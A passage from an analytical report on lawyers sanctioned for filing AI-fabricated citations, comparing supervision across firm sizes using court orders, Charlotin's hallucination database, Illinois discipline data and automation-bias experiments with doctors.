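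Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case. He fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each because a signer cannot delegate the duty to check. He also observed that they could have spotted the problem without looking anything up. The invented citations had no page references and gave only a year where the format calls for a full date. Lawyers get the full date automatically when they copy a citation from a research database.

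The defendants had pointed to possible AI use on January 29. By their own account, the plaintiffs' lawyers realised something was wrong only when Rankin issued his order on February 6. They then withdrew the motions within a day, paid the other side's costs and told the truth, which reduced the penalties. Rankin could have held both firms jointly responsible under Rule 11 but chose not to pursue either. Morgan & Morgan had trained its staff not to use the software in this way and had since added a warning that users must acknowledge. Rankin thought anything further was unnecessary for deterrence.

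In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a reviewer added the false citations to two motions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, William Cranford, a lawyer at Butler Snow, drafted the motions for Alabama's former prisons commissioner and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, the partner Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them and returned the drafts. Cranford corrected typographical errors, then signed and filed the motions. He did not normally check citations that a supervisor had added. William Lunsford, the head of the practice group, never read the first motion. He replied to the second within about fifteen minutes, having looked mainly at the facts and headings because Reeves had already reviewed it.

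Each of the three men assumed that another had done the checking, as one would expect from Sagan's argument about redundant guards. Rank made this worse because Cranford, who handled the motions last and signed them, was also the least likely to question a partner's research.

Since June 2023, Butler Snow had required its lawyers to get written permission from a practice group leader before using AI tools for research, and then to check the results fully by traditional methods. Reeves admitted breaking that policy. After the plaintiff's lawyers exposed five bad citations, Butler Snow hired another firm, whose 28 reviewers went through more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. That result is reassuring about the firm's past work, but it also shows how a team can go for years without a second check and never notice, because reliable drafters make no errors that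 a second check would have caught.

Judge Anna Manasco reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. They also had to disclose the order to their clients, opponents and judges in all pending matters, according to Legal AI Governance, a website that tracks such cases. Manasco thought fines had plainly failed to deter other lawyers. She released two colleagues who were named on the motions but had no part in them.

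She also released the firm, finding that it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct. Rule 11 presumes that a firm shares responsibility, which would have put Butler Snow in a much weaker position, but the rule does not cover motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Manasco relied instead on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something close to it. A firm that has a written policy and warns its lawyers will seldom meet that standard.

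EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach* questions whether penalties this heavy are needed and argues for a more calibrated approach. A heavy penalty is easiest to justify for Lunsford, whose first response to the accusation was to ask to miss the hearing. It is harder to justify for Cranford, although Manasco was surely right that even a spot check would have exposed the problem.

In Lacey v. State Farm, a lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to K&L Gates, whose lawyers built it into a brief. According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. Today's General Counsel's *Sanctions for Undisclosed AI Use Underscore Risks of Generative Tools in Litigation* (2025) reports that nine of the 27 citations were wrong and at least two of the cases did not exist.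 After a warning, the lawyers filed a revised brief that still contained false citations.

Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed as special master for part of the case, wrote that the false authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he looked them up. He struck the brief and denied the plaintiffs the evidence they were seeking. The firms had to pay $31,100, made up of $26,100 for the special master's fees and $5,000 for defence costs (Mealey's *Special Master Imposes $31,100 In Costs After Attorneys' AI Briefing Errors*, 2025). No individual lawyer had to pay, and the Daily Journal's *Law firms sanctioned for using AI to cite fake cases* (2025) reports that Wilner spared them because they had apologised and taken responsibility. He called the episode a "collective debacle", according to the ABA Journal. It is the kind of team error for which Schneyer wanted regulators to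 discipline firms.

By contrast, a bankruptcy judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded a lawyer for filings with fabricated citations but did not sanction Gordon Rees, the large firm where she had worked. In his November 2025 order, he wrote that Cassie Preston, a former senior counsel at the firm, had "doubled down, tripled down, and quadrupled down" on unsupported arguments, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025). The firm had apologised and agreed to cover other parties' legal fees.

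In 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious firms, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for AI errors that opposing counsel had found in a filing. The firm told the judge that its lawyers had not followed its AI policy and that a separate review of the citations had also missed the errors. This case is the hardest to reconcile with the theory that fabrications survive only when the second reader doesn't check the citations. If the reviewers opened every cited case, they should have caught the errors.

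### Hill v. Workday: a fine for failing to supervise

In all these cases, the supervisors who paid sanctions had signed the brief or let others use their names, so judges could treat them as careless signers. *Hill v. Workday* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, comes closer to punishing poor supervision itself.

Lenden Webb owns a small California firm that represented Anthony Hill, a former in-house lawyer at the software company Workday, in his discrimination suit against the company. In July 2025 Webb's associate Katherine Cervantes prepared Hill's part of a joint letter to the court about a discovery dispute, using CoCounsel, an AI research tool from Westlaw that the firm had just acquired. The letter cited one case that did not exist and misdescribed another. According to the court's earlier order in *Hill v. Workday* (2025), Cervantes asked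 a paralegal to review the citations and signed the letter without looking at the false one herself. Webb had not read the letter, though his name was in the signature block.

Cervantes first suggested a software glitch and later a copying error. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang doubted both explanations because the party names, docket number, date and court in the citation did not match one another. He admonished her and ordered four hours of training. He counted her inexperience in her favour, although Webb later told the judge that he had worked with her for seven years.

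Webb missed the hearing because he was taking a deposition elsewhere. He then failed to answer an order to explain himself and said no notice had reached him. Kang eventually accepted these explanations, so the penalty was mainly for what Webb had failed to do before the letter went out. On April 28, 2026, Kang ordered him to pay $1,001 personally, take four hours of training, half of it on supervising junior staff, and circulate the order throughout the firm. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes a fine imposed mainly for poor supervision as apparently rare. Kang may have chosen $1,001 because California lawyers must report most court fines to the state bar, but not those under $1,000.

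Kang could not use Rule 11 because the letter concerned discovery. He relied on the court's inherent power and on its local rules, which require lawyers to follow California's professional rules, including the duty to supervise in Rule 5.1. A judge could therefore enforce that duty within the case, although bar regulators normally enforce it.

Kang wrote that a supervising lawyer should, at a minimum, read and understand every pleading and check its citations. This is a demanding standard, since many partners would take the "reasonable efforts" that Rule 5.1 requires to mean a sound system and some spot checks. Webb offered a system. His firm had bought citation-checking software, now required staff to read each cited case, and held weekly training sessions. Kang gave him credit for this but noted "with some lingering concern" that Webb had not described any procedure for checking citations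 himself.

Webb also told the court that a sales representative had said there was "no way" the tool could invent a case, though he had read the vendor's disclaimer about accuracy. A small firm has nobody whose job is to test such a claim, whereas Butler Snow had a committee on AI.

A $1,001 sanction is a weak deterrent. It would pay for only two or three of the $400 checks in the earlier example, so skipping them would still make sense on purely financial grounds. The publicity and any report to the bar probably matter more.

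### The three-part test

Kang drew on a framework from another case, and news of his order gave it wider circulation. It comes from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma's *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), in which Magistrate Judge Jason Robertson set out three factors for cases of AI fabrication:

- **Verification and inquiry:** whether a human being confirmed every cited authority in a recognised legal source before filing.
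- **Candor and correction:** whether the lawyers promptly disclosed the use of AI and corrected the record once they knew of the errors.
- **Accountability and supervision:** whether supervising or associated lawyers exercised the oversight that Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require, and whether the firm had safeguards.

Robertson wrote that, under the third factor, a court also considers the "institutional culture" that let unchecked citations into the filings. A firm's lack of an AI policy counts against it and is not a defence. Kang quoted this passage but did not go through the factors one by one in judging Webb.

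Robertson did apply them one by one. Harrison Howie had signed eleven filings containing 28 false or misleading citations, half of them to nonexistent cases. He said that he had used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive and that it had changed his citations. When the defendants reported that they could not find several cases, he asked to amend the filings to fix "clerical and formatting errors". Three other lawyers were on the record for the same clients, and none had checked the citations. Ryan Scott had referred the case and relied on the filings at hearings. Sach Oliver, the managing partner of the referring firm, had no policy on AI use by outside lawyers. Gary Buckles, the local counsel, had joined "as a favor" and never read the filings.

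Howie paid $3,000, Scott $2,000 and Oliver $1,000. Buckles received a reprimand and may not sponsor out-of-state lawyers in the district for a year. Howie's and Oliver's firms had to split the defendants' costs of $23,495.90, almost four times the combined fines, so Oliver's firm was paying for a lawyer it did not employ. Robertson had considered fining Howie alone at least $10,000 but reduced the fines because all four eventually accepted responsibility.

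A New York trial judge, Linda Kevins, soon adopted the test. A recently qualified associate at the firm Milber Makris had filed a brief with two invented cases, which opposing counsel discovered. She said that she had copied it from another lawyer's brief without checking, and denied using AI. Kevins wrote in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* (2026) that the denial was unconvincing, but that either account would justify a sanction. The associate's supervisor, Thomas Fleming, had given the brief some review but had not noticed the invented cases. The firm had recently acquired Westlaw's AI version, and Fleming told the court that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff". Kevins could not see how someone without that knowledge could supervise an associate's use of the tool.

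Fleming and the associate were fined $1,000 each, and the firm had to pay the other side $8,000. The firm's handbook had provisions on AI, as Butler Snow's policies did, but they did not help the firm much. Fleming conceded that they might not cover copying from a brief somebody else had written with AI. He and another senior lawyer had also revised the associate's letter of apology, which admitted to "citation inaccuracies" but did not mention invented cases. Because New York's professional rules also bind firms, Kevins could find the firm at fault.

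### Lawyers working alone and lawyers who hired help

When a lawyer works alone, fewer people appear in the sanctions order. Glenn Ellis, a solo practitioner in Philadelphia, relied exclusively on an AI tool for a brief that cited erroneous authorities. A federal judge called this reckless and ordered him to pay the other side's fees and costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Attorney's 'Reckless' AI Use Demands Sanctions* (2025).

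In Noland v. Land of the Free, a 2025 California appeal, the lawyer tried to arrange a second check. He wrote drafts, had ChatGPT improve them and ran the results through other AI systems to look for errors, but he did not verify the citations himself. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The table of earlier cases that Kevins attached to her ruling lists Claude, Gemini and Grok alongside ChatGPT. A chatbot that proofreads a brief without searching a legal database can judge a citation by little except how plausible it looks, so it may well miss the same errors as the system that made them. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 and published its opinion as a warning that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. It awarded the opponents no fees because they had not alerted the court to the fabrications.

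False citations can hurt clients more than the lawyers who file them. In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a New York lawyer kept filing false citations after being warned, and in 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a ruling on the merits. In Whiting v. City of Athens the same year, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen false or misleading citations. They had declined to answer the court's questions about how they prepared the briefs, which is one reason such records sometimes contain little detail about how the work was done.

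Some lawyers hire outside help, which can create a chain of people who each rely on the next. In Dehghani v. Castro, another case in Kevins's table, a New Mexico lawyer paid LAWCLERK, a freelance service, to write a brief and signed it without checking it. He had to pay $1,500 and report both himself and the freelancer to the disciplinary authorities. Several other cases in the table involve clerks and paralegals without a law licence. In one from Maryland, the lawyer admitted that he did not typically read the cases he cited.

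Frankfurt Kurnit's *Another Week, Another AI Hallucination Sanction With a Twist* describes a partner who blamed both the contract lawyer she had hired to write a brief and the junior lawyer who was meant to supervise the contract lawyer. She also claimed to have reviewed the brief herself. The judge replied, in effect, that anyone who had reviewed it would have removed the fictitious citations. Two lawyers were supposed to have read the brief after it was drafted.

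Local counsel are another kind of hired check. Courts want someone on the case who knows the local rules and answers to local judges, so a solo practitioner from another state may get a second reader whether or not they want one. The cases of Goody and Buckles show that the role can be nominal. Courts disagree about how severely to punish local counsel who don't check the work. Goody paid $1,000 and Buckles lost the right to sponsor out-of-state lawyers for a year, while a Delaware court did not fine local counsel.

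### England: asking about the leaders

In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two cases together. In Ayinde v. London Borough of Haringey, a trainee barrister had drafted a claim citing five cases that did not exist, and the law centre that instructed her had relied on it. In Al-Haroun v. Qatar National Bank, a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research in a filing, and 18 of the 45 cases cited were fictitious.

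The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and raised questions about the people who had trained and supervised the barrister. The judges said that existing guidance on AI was not enough on its own, so managing partners and heads of chambers must take practical and effective measures to make sure that lawyers follow it. In future cases of this kind, the court would ask whether they had done so.

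Most barristers in England are self-employed. They share premises and staff in groups called chambers but have no partners who are liable for their work. The judges were therefore asking for something like firm-level supervision of people who do not belong to a firm. American courts have no obvious equivalent to a head of chambers to question about a solo practitioner.

### How the cases compare

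The table leaves out cases where too little is known about the review.

| Case | Who raised the error | What the other reviewers did | Penalties for individuals | Payment by firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wadsworth | Opponent, then judge | Supervisor and local counsel never saw the motions | $3,000 and removal; $1,000; $1,000 | None |
| Johnson | Opponent | One partner added the false citations; another skimmed one motion | Three lawyers reprimanded, disqualified and referred | None |
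| Lacey | Special master | Second firm used the outline unchecked | None | $31,100 between two firms |
| Mattox | Opponent, then judge | Three other lawyers on the case did not check | $3,000; $2,000; $1,000; a reprimand | $23,496 between two firms |
| Hill | Judge | Paralegal missed the error; owner did not read the letter | Training for both lawyers; $1,001 for the owner | None |
| Cassata | Opponent | Supervisor's review found nothing | $1,000 each for two lawyers | $8,000 |
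| Noland | Appeal court | Other AI systems looked for errors | $10,000 | None |
| Dehghani | Judge | Signer did not check the freelancer's brief | $1,500 and a report to the disciplinary authorities | None |

In every case in the table, someone outside the office that filed the brief raised the error first. Opposing lawyers have the strongest motive to look, but they don't reliably catch errors. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), the judge found several non-existent cases while researching the motion and asked the opposing lawyers to explain why they had not noticed. Wilner was nearly misled himself.

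Having more lawyers on a case did not reliably mean more checking. Lexos Media had five lawyers in its patent suit against Overstock, according to FindLaw. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas records that one of them drafted a brief with AI without confirming its authorities, and that Overstock exposed the errors in its reply. Public offices are vulnerable too. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal prosecutor submitted an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations. The judge limited the sanction to a public reprimand because the prosecutor had already suffered professionally.

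Once someone had raised a concern, a firm had a second chance to use its extra people, and several used it badly. The lawyers in Lacey fixed the errors they knew about and left others in. In Cassata, two senior lawyers worked on a letter that was less than frank. But NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) uses an Oregon case, Green Building Initiative v. Peacock, to show that a firm that is forthright with the court may avoid sanctions.

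Judges have no settled view on when the firm itself should pay. Having a policy before the error helped Morgan & Morgan and Butler Snow, and lacking one hurt Oliver's firm. This gives firms a good reason to write policies but a weaker one to find out whether anybody follows them, which is what the insurers Baker and Swedloff describe would want to know. A policy does not always protect a firm, though, and in Cassata the firm paid despite its handbook. The court released Butler Snow, but the firm still paid for the outside review and three of its lawyers had to leave the case.

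The fines in Noland and Whiting exceed anything an individual paid in the firm cases, but the conduct differed too much to show that courts treat solo practitioners more harshly. Lawyers who refuse to explain themselves pay more wherever they work, and disqualification may cost a partner more than $15,000. The cases do show that a firm can spread the cost. In Mattox, three lawyers and two firms shared about $29,500, while in Noland one lawyer paid the whole fine.

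### Corrections that never reach a judge

With the possible exception of Sullivan & Cromwell, the firm cases fit the prediction in the previous section that when a firm files an invented case, the second reader usually hasn't looked it up. But they would fit almost regardless of how well firms check their work.

Suppose 100 drafts, each with one fabricated case, go to 100 second readers. Ninety readers open every citation and remove the fabrication, while ten skim and miss it. Only the ten missed fabrications reach a judge, so someone who read only the sanctions orders would conclude that second readers never open citations, although nine out of ten do. If ninety readers skimmed and ten checked, there would be nine times as many orders, but each would describe much the same failure.

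A partner who crosses out a false citation leaves no public record, and neither does a firm that withdraws a brief within Rule 11's 21 days. The orders are therefore good evidence of how review fails, but almost useless for estimating how often it succeeds. They also depend on the memories of people whose licences are at risk. Cervantes changed her explanation between her written statement and the hearing, and Kevins did not believe the associate in Cassata. Supervisors also have mixed motives, because one who says "I never saw it" avoids the charge of missing an obvious fake but admits to not supervising.

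Sanctions orders also leave out the errors that solo practitioners catch in their own work. A lawyer who finds and deletes an invented case from her brief before filing it has done everything a large firm's reviewers could have done, and the court never learns of the error.

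## How often lone practitioners appear among the recorded cases

Comparing lone practitioners with large firms requires collecting and counting sanctions orders. Most counts start from a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began in April 2025. He wanted to know whether hallucinations, the false material that AI systems make up, were really a problem in court. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The database held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026.

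### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a case when a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions, which he calls a judgment call. The database excludes fake citations that nobody noticed or that the judge ignored.

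Vaquill (2026) downloaded the data on October 12, 2026, when 1,492 of the 2,184 cases came from the United States. Self-represented litigants, who conduct a case without a lawyer, accounted for 885 of the American cases, and lawyers for 587. Many entries involve no penalty. Only 116 of the lawyer cases were marked as leading to a professional sanction, and 158 had a dollar figure, with a median of $3,000. Not every case involves an invented authority. Demir (2026) notes in *Commit or Abstain?* that in 933 of the 2,203 cases then listed, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

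The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. Some of it is probably due to delays in adding cases to the database. The database grew by 150 cases between October 12 and November 23, more than the 117 it had for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from earlier quarters.

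Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The software company Clio reached a similar view when the American total was about 955. Its *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compared that total with the roughly 40 million court cases filed since the start of 2023, which gives a rate of about one in 41,000. Clio notes that this rate excludes errors nobody caught. The 40 million also includes a great many cases in which nobody used AI, although that group may be shrinking quickly. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection.

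### Pfefferkorn's count by firm size

The database does not record the size of a lawyer's firm, so Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, looked it up for her study, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* She downloaded the American entries on October 9, 2025, and kept those involving a lawyer, a paralegal or a federal defender. After she removed a duplicate and two cases in which the litigants had actually represented themselves, 114 cases remained, decided between June 2023 and October 2025.

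She read the orders to find out who had filed the bad papers, and checked the court docket when an order did not name them. She took firm sizes from firms' websites and industry directories, but some were guesses. If a lawyer had no website of their own and practised under a name like "Law Office of Jane Smith", she recorded them as solo. When several firms were involved in a filing, she counted each of them unless the court had blamed only one.

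The count included 129 firms, two of them government offices. Solo practices made up 65 of the 129 (50.4%), and firms of two to 25 lawyers made up another 51 (39.5%). Four firms had 26 to 100 lawyers, and seven (5.4%) had more than 100. Four of these eleven larger firms came from the Wadsworth, Johnson and Lacey cases.

The guesses probably matter little. If ten of the 65 "solos" had a partner, solo practices would still make up 43% of the total. The rule for counting firms is a bit more of a problem, because an error that starts in a large firm can add a small firm to the count when a local lawyer has also signed. The study also counts incidents, so a careless lawyer can be counted more than once. Five lawyers, all solo or in small firms, account for twelve of the 114 cases.

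A bigger limitation is the age of Pfefferkorn's sample. The number of American lawyer cases in the database has grown about fivefold since she downloaded it, and the errors at Gordon Rees and Sullivan & Cromwell came to light too late to be included. Nobody seems to have published a newer count by firm size. Feldman reviewed 100 recent lawyer cases from the same database in *After the Hallucination* (2026), but studied how candid the lawyers were once the error was known.

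### Comparing the cases with the profession

Solo practices make up half of the firms, but this alone does not show that they are overrepresented. If half of all lawyers in private practice worked alone, this share would be expected by chance. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, but she did not compare her figures with how common such practices are overall.

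The Illinois Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC) asks lawyers about the size of their practice when they register. Its *2025 Annual Report* gives the results for 49,667 lawyers in private practice. The table compares these results with Pfefferkorn's firms, excluding the two government offices.

| Size of practice | Share of Illinois private practitioners | Share of firms in Pfefferkorn's cases | Second share divided by first |
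|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 24.3% | 51.2% | 2.1 |
| 2–25 lawyers | 32.2% | 40.2% | 1.2 |
| 26–100 lawyers | 12.7% | 3.1% | 0.25 |
| More than 100 lawyers | 30.7% | 5.5% | 0.18 |

Solo practitioners appear in the recorded cases at about twice their share of lawyers, and lawyers at the largest firms at less than a fifth of theirs. A solo practitioner is therefore twelve times as likely to appear as a lawyer at one of the largest firms. The sample includes only seven large firms, so allowing for chance alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from about five to 25.

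The comparison is per lawyer and would look very different per firm. At these rates, a 500-lawyer firm is about 43 times as likely to appear in the database as any one solo practitioner, only because it has more people who could make the mistake. Neither figure measures the risk of a single brief, but the per-lawyer rate is closer to what a client assessing that risk needs.

Solo lawyers appear 1.7 times as often as lawyers in firms of two to 25, who appear about five times as often as those in firms of 26 to 100. This pattern is hard to explain if the main protection is a colleague who reads the brief, because the rate should then fall sharply between one lawyer and two. Perhaps having a colleague does not help much until the firm is also big enough to have written procedures and staff who check citations. Or perhaps firms above 25 lawyers do different work for different clients. Pfefferkorn's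 two-to-25 band is too wide to separate two-lawyer offices from 20-lawyer ones, and the band above it has only four firms.

### Ordinary discipline

Of the 63 lawyers the Illinois Supreme Court disciplined in 2025 for misconduct of all kinds, 38 (60%) practised alone, according to the same annual report. That is about 2.5 times the solo share of private practice. Without the six who worked for the government or a company, the figure rises to 67%, or 2.7 times the solo share.

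Only two of the disciplined lawyers came from firms with more than 25 lawyers. Solo practitioners were therefore about 34 times as likely to face discipline as lawyers in those firms. The equivalent ratio for Pfefferkorn's cases is about 11. With so few large-firm lawyers in either group, the difference may well be due to chance, but there is no sign here that AI has widened the gap between solo and large-firm lawyers.

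Schneyer's figures show that the gap already existed in 1981–82, which counts against any explanation that depends on something peculiar to AI. Supervision could still matter, since a solo lawyer in 1981 had no second reader either.

Disciplinary cases are an imperfect comparison because most concern other kinds of wrongdoing. Of the 48 formal complaints that the ARDC filed with its hearing board in 2025, 31 alleged fraud or deception, 15 alleged mishandling of clients' money and only one alleged incompetent representation. A partner who reviews briefs would have prevented few of the alleged violations, though a firm's bookkeeper might have prevented some of the mishandling of money.

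Clients and former clients prompted half of the ARDC's investigations in 2025, while opposing counsel prompted 2.6% and judges 0.6%. Fabricated citations, by contrast, mostly come to light through opponents and judges. Solo practitioners are over-represented in both groups of cases, so their clients' readiness to complain cannot be the whole explanation.

Only 22 complaints, or 0.4%, came from the lawyer's own firm or employer. Firms presumably deal with many problems privately, which a solo practitioner cannot do. Illinois regulators also seldom pursue supervisors. Of the charges they opened in 2025, 20 alleged a failure to supervise under Rules 5.1 and 5.3, as did none of the 48 formal complaints, while 1,335 charges alleged neglect. Both facts make large firms look better in the disciplinary record than they are.

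### Other explanations for the gap

The Illinois total includes many large-firm lawyers who never litigate, such as those who negotiate mergers or draft loan agreements. Large firms also put several lawyers on one brief. If two-thirds of solos but only a third of large-firm lawyers litigated, and each solo litigator filed three times as many briefs as a large-firm litigator, solos would file six times as many briefs per lawyer. The twelvefold gap would then shrink to a twofold gap per brief. These figures are invented but not implausible. The gap would disappear only if solos filed about twelve times as many briefs per lawyer, which seems like a lot.

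Illinois may also not represent the country well. Chicago has many big firms, so solos probably make up a larger share of private practice elsewhere. If the national figures were 35% for solos and 20% for firms above 100 lawyers, the gap would be about fivefold. The Illinois data are also flawed because about a third of the state's registered lawyers are based outside it, and until the 2026 cycle the registration form carried over each lawyer's old answers.

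Practice area and type of client are harder to separate from firm size. Large firms mostly represent companies, while solos mostly represent individuals, who can pay for fewer hours. In Pfefferkorn's sample, the plaintiff's side filed the faulty papers in 64 cases and the defendant's side in 35. Criminal and family matters produce the most disciplinary charges in Illinois. Vaquill found that contract disputes were the most common of the lawyer cases in Charlotin's database, followed by personal injury and similar claims, civil rights and employment. Firms of every size work in these fields, so it should be possible to compare solos with larger firms within one of them, but nobody seems to have done so.

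Differences in detection probably exaggerate the gap. A solo lawyer who sues a company often faces a large firm with the staff to look up every citation, but may not have time to check the firm's citations in return. But the database may miss more errors by solo lawyers, who do much of the everyday divorce and criminal work in state courts. State courts hear most American lawsuits, yet UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts about 720 of the 1,058 American cases then in the database in federal court. Charlotin may also find large firms' mistakes more easily because reporters like to write about them.

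Money affects which tools a lawyer uses. Demir cites tests in which AI research tools sold to lawyers gave false answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, and general-purpose models to at least 58%. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, but a gap of that size could by itself explain much of how often solo practitioners appear in the recorded cases. Courts rarely find out which tool a lawyer used. Of the 587 lawyer cases that Vaquill counted, only 117 named the tool. About half of those mentioned ChatGPT, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product made for lawyers. If tools are the main cause, a better research subscription would help a solo practitioner more than a second reader would.

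Pfefferkorn points to overwork, illness and caring for relatives, all of which are harder to manage without colleagues. The Illinois discipline figures only weakly support personal problems as an explanation. The ARDC identified an impairment, such as depression or alcohol misuse, in 12 of the 38 disciplined solos and in five of the 16 disciplined lawyers from firms of two to ten, almost the same proportion. Age differs far more, with about 58% of solos in Illinois aged 60 or older, against 15% of lawyers in firms of more than 100. It is not known whether older lawyers are more easily fooled by a chatbot or just less likely to use one.

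Of these explanations, the difference in how many briefs each lawyer files probably accounts for the largest share of the gap. Missing supervision remains a plausible cause of part of the rest, but these figures don't show how much. Comparing solos with firms of two or three lawyers would be more informative, provided both groups filed the same kinds of case in the same courts. Their clients and budgets would be similar, so the main difference would be whether a lawyer had a colleague to ask.

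### People with neither a firm nor a licence

Self-represented litigants are the largest group in the American data. Pfefferkorn left them out of her analysis, but her download contained 160 cases involving them and 114 involving lawyers, which puts their share at 58%. The UNC Law Library reported about 60% in June 2026, and Vaquill's count in October works out at 59%. The total grew more than fivefold over that year while their share hardly changed, so whatever drove the growth seems to have affected lawyers and non-lawyers about equally.

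People representing themselves make up a much smaller share of litigants than of the database, at least in federal court. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards. If nearly all defendants have lawyers, people representing themselves make up about 8.5% of all parties, and their share of the database is roughly seven times that. The true multiple is probably lower, because the database also covers state courts, where appearing without a lawyer is much more common.

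Self-represented litigants have no supervising partner, no insurer and no licence to lose. But they have a strong reason to check their citations, because citing an invented case mostly hurts their own chances, while a careless lawyer's mistake mostly hurts the client. The large number of cases involving self-represented litigants therefore suggests that they don't know they need to check, or have no good way to do it.

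*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) cites court decisions that say much the same. People without lawyers lack access to commercial legal databases and are often unaware that AI can make up cases. Courts could warn them, but the instructions they give self-represented litigants do not mention AI, according to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Their example is a New Jersey guide from December 2024.

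Liu and colleagues also tested eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting tasks. GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken, got 6.57% of its citations wrong and did worse than some of its predecessors. At that rate, if errors are independent, a brief with twelve citations has a 56% chance of containing at least one wrong citation. A litigant who files several such briefs without checking them will almost certainly submit a wrong citation to a court.

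Judges have mostly been lenient with self-represented litigants. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found at least 24 in the database who had been ordered to pay money since the second half of 2023. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that many of them were also vexatious, meaning they repeatedly bring groundless cases, and that the hallucinations were often only one factor in the penalty.

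Software may be the only check this group has on its work. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a version of GPT-5 that could search legal databases and the web caught every citation to a nonexistent case and 84% of the passages that misrepresented a real one. It caught only 18% of wrong page references, because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project that check citations against real court records, but a litigant who doesn't know that chatbots can invent cases is unlikely to look for them.

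## Experiments on whether professionals catch errors in AI work

In an experiment, researchers know where the errors are, often because they planted them, so they can count both the errors people catch and the ones they miss. Sanctions orders record only the errors that reviewers missed. Most of these experiments study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or evidence should have led one to reject it.

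### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The gap is averaged over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three.

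The doctors could choose whether to look at the AI's advice, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. That is five times what the judge in Hill v. Workday ordered for the two lawyers, yet it evidently did not fully protect the doctors from the AI's errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether they would have done even worse without the training.

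Seniority more visibly helps professionals catch errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

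The most senior radiologists therefore got more than twice as many of these mammograms right as the juniors did, but still got most of them wrong. This somewhat supports having partners read associates' work. But the advantage comes from experience, which a solo lawyer with thirty years in practice also has.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that the AI made on its own. They gave 46 physicians, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer and the medical sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

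In 48 cases, a doctor started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. The doctors kept the right answer in 31 of them. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only eight of the 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to see convincing or unconvincing sources, so the wrong answers with apparent support may have been harder to reject for other reasons. The pattern is still worrying for lawyers, because the closest legal equivalent of a source that seems to support a wrong answer is a real decision that appears to say what the brief claims.

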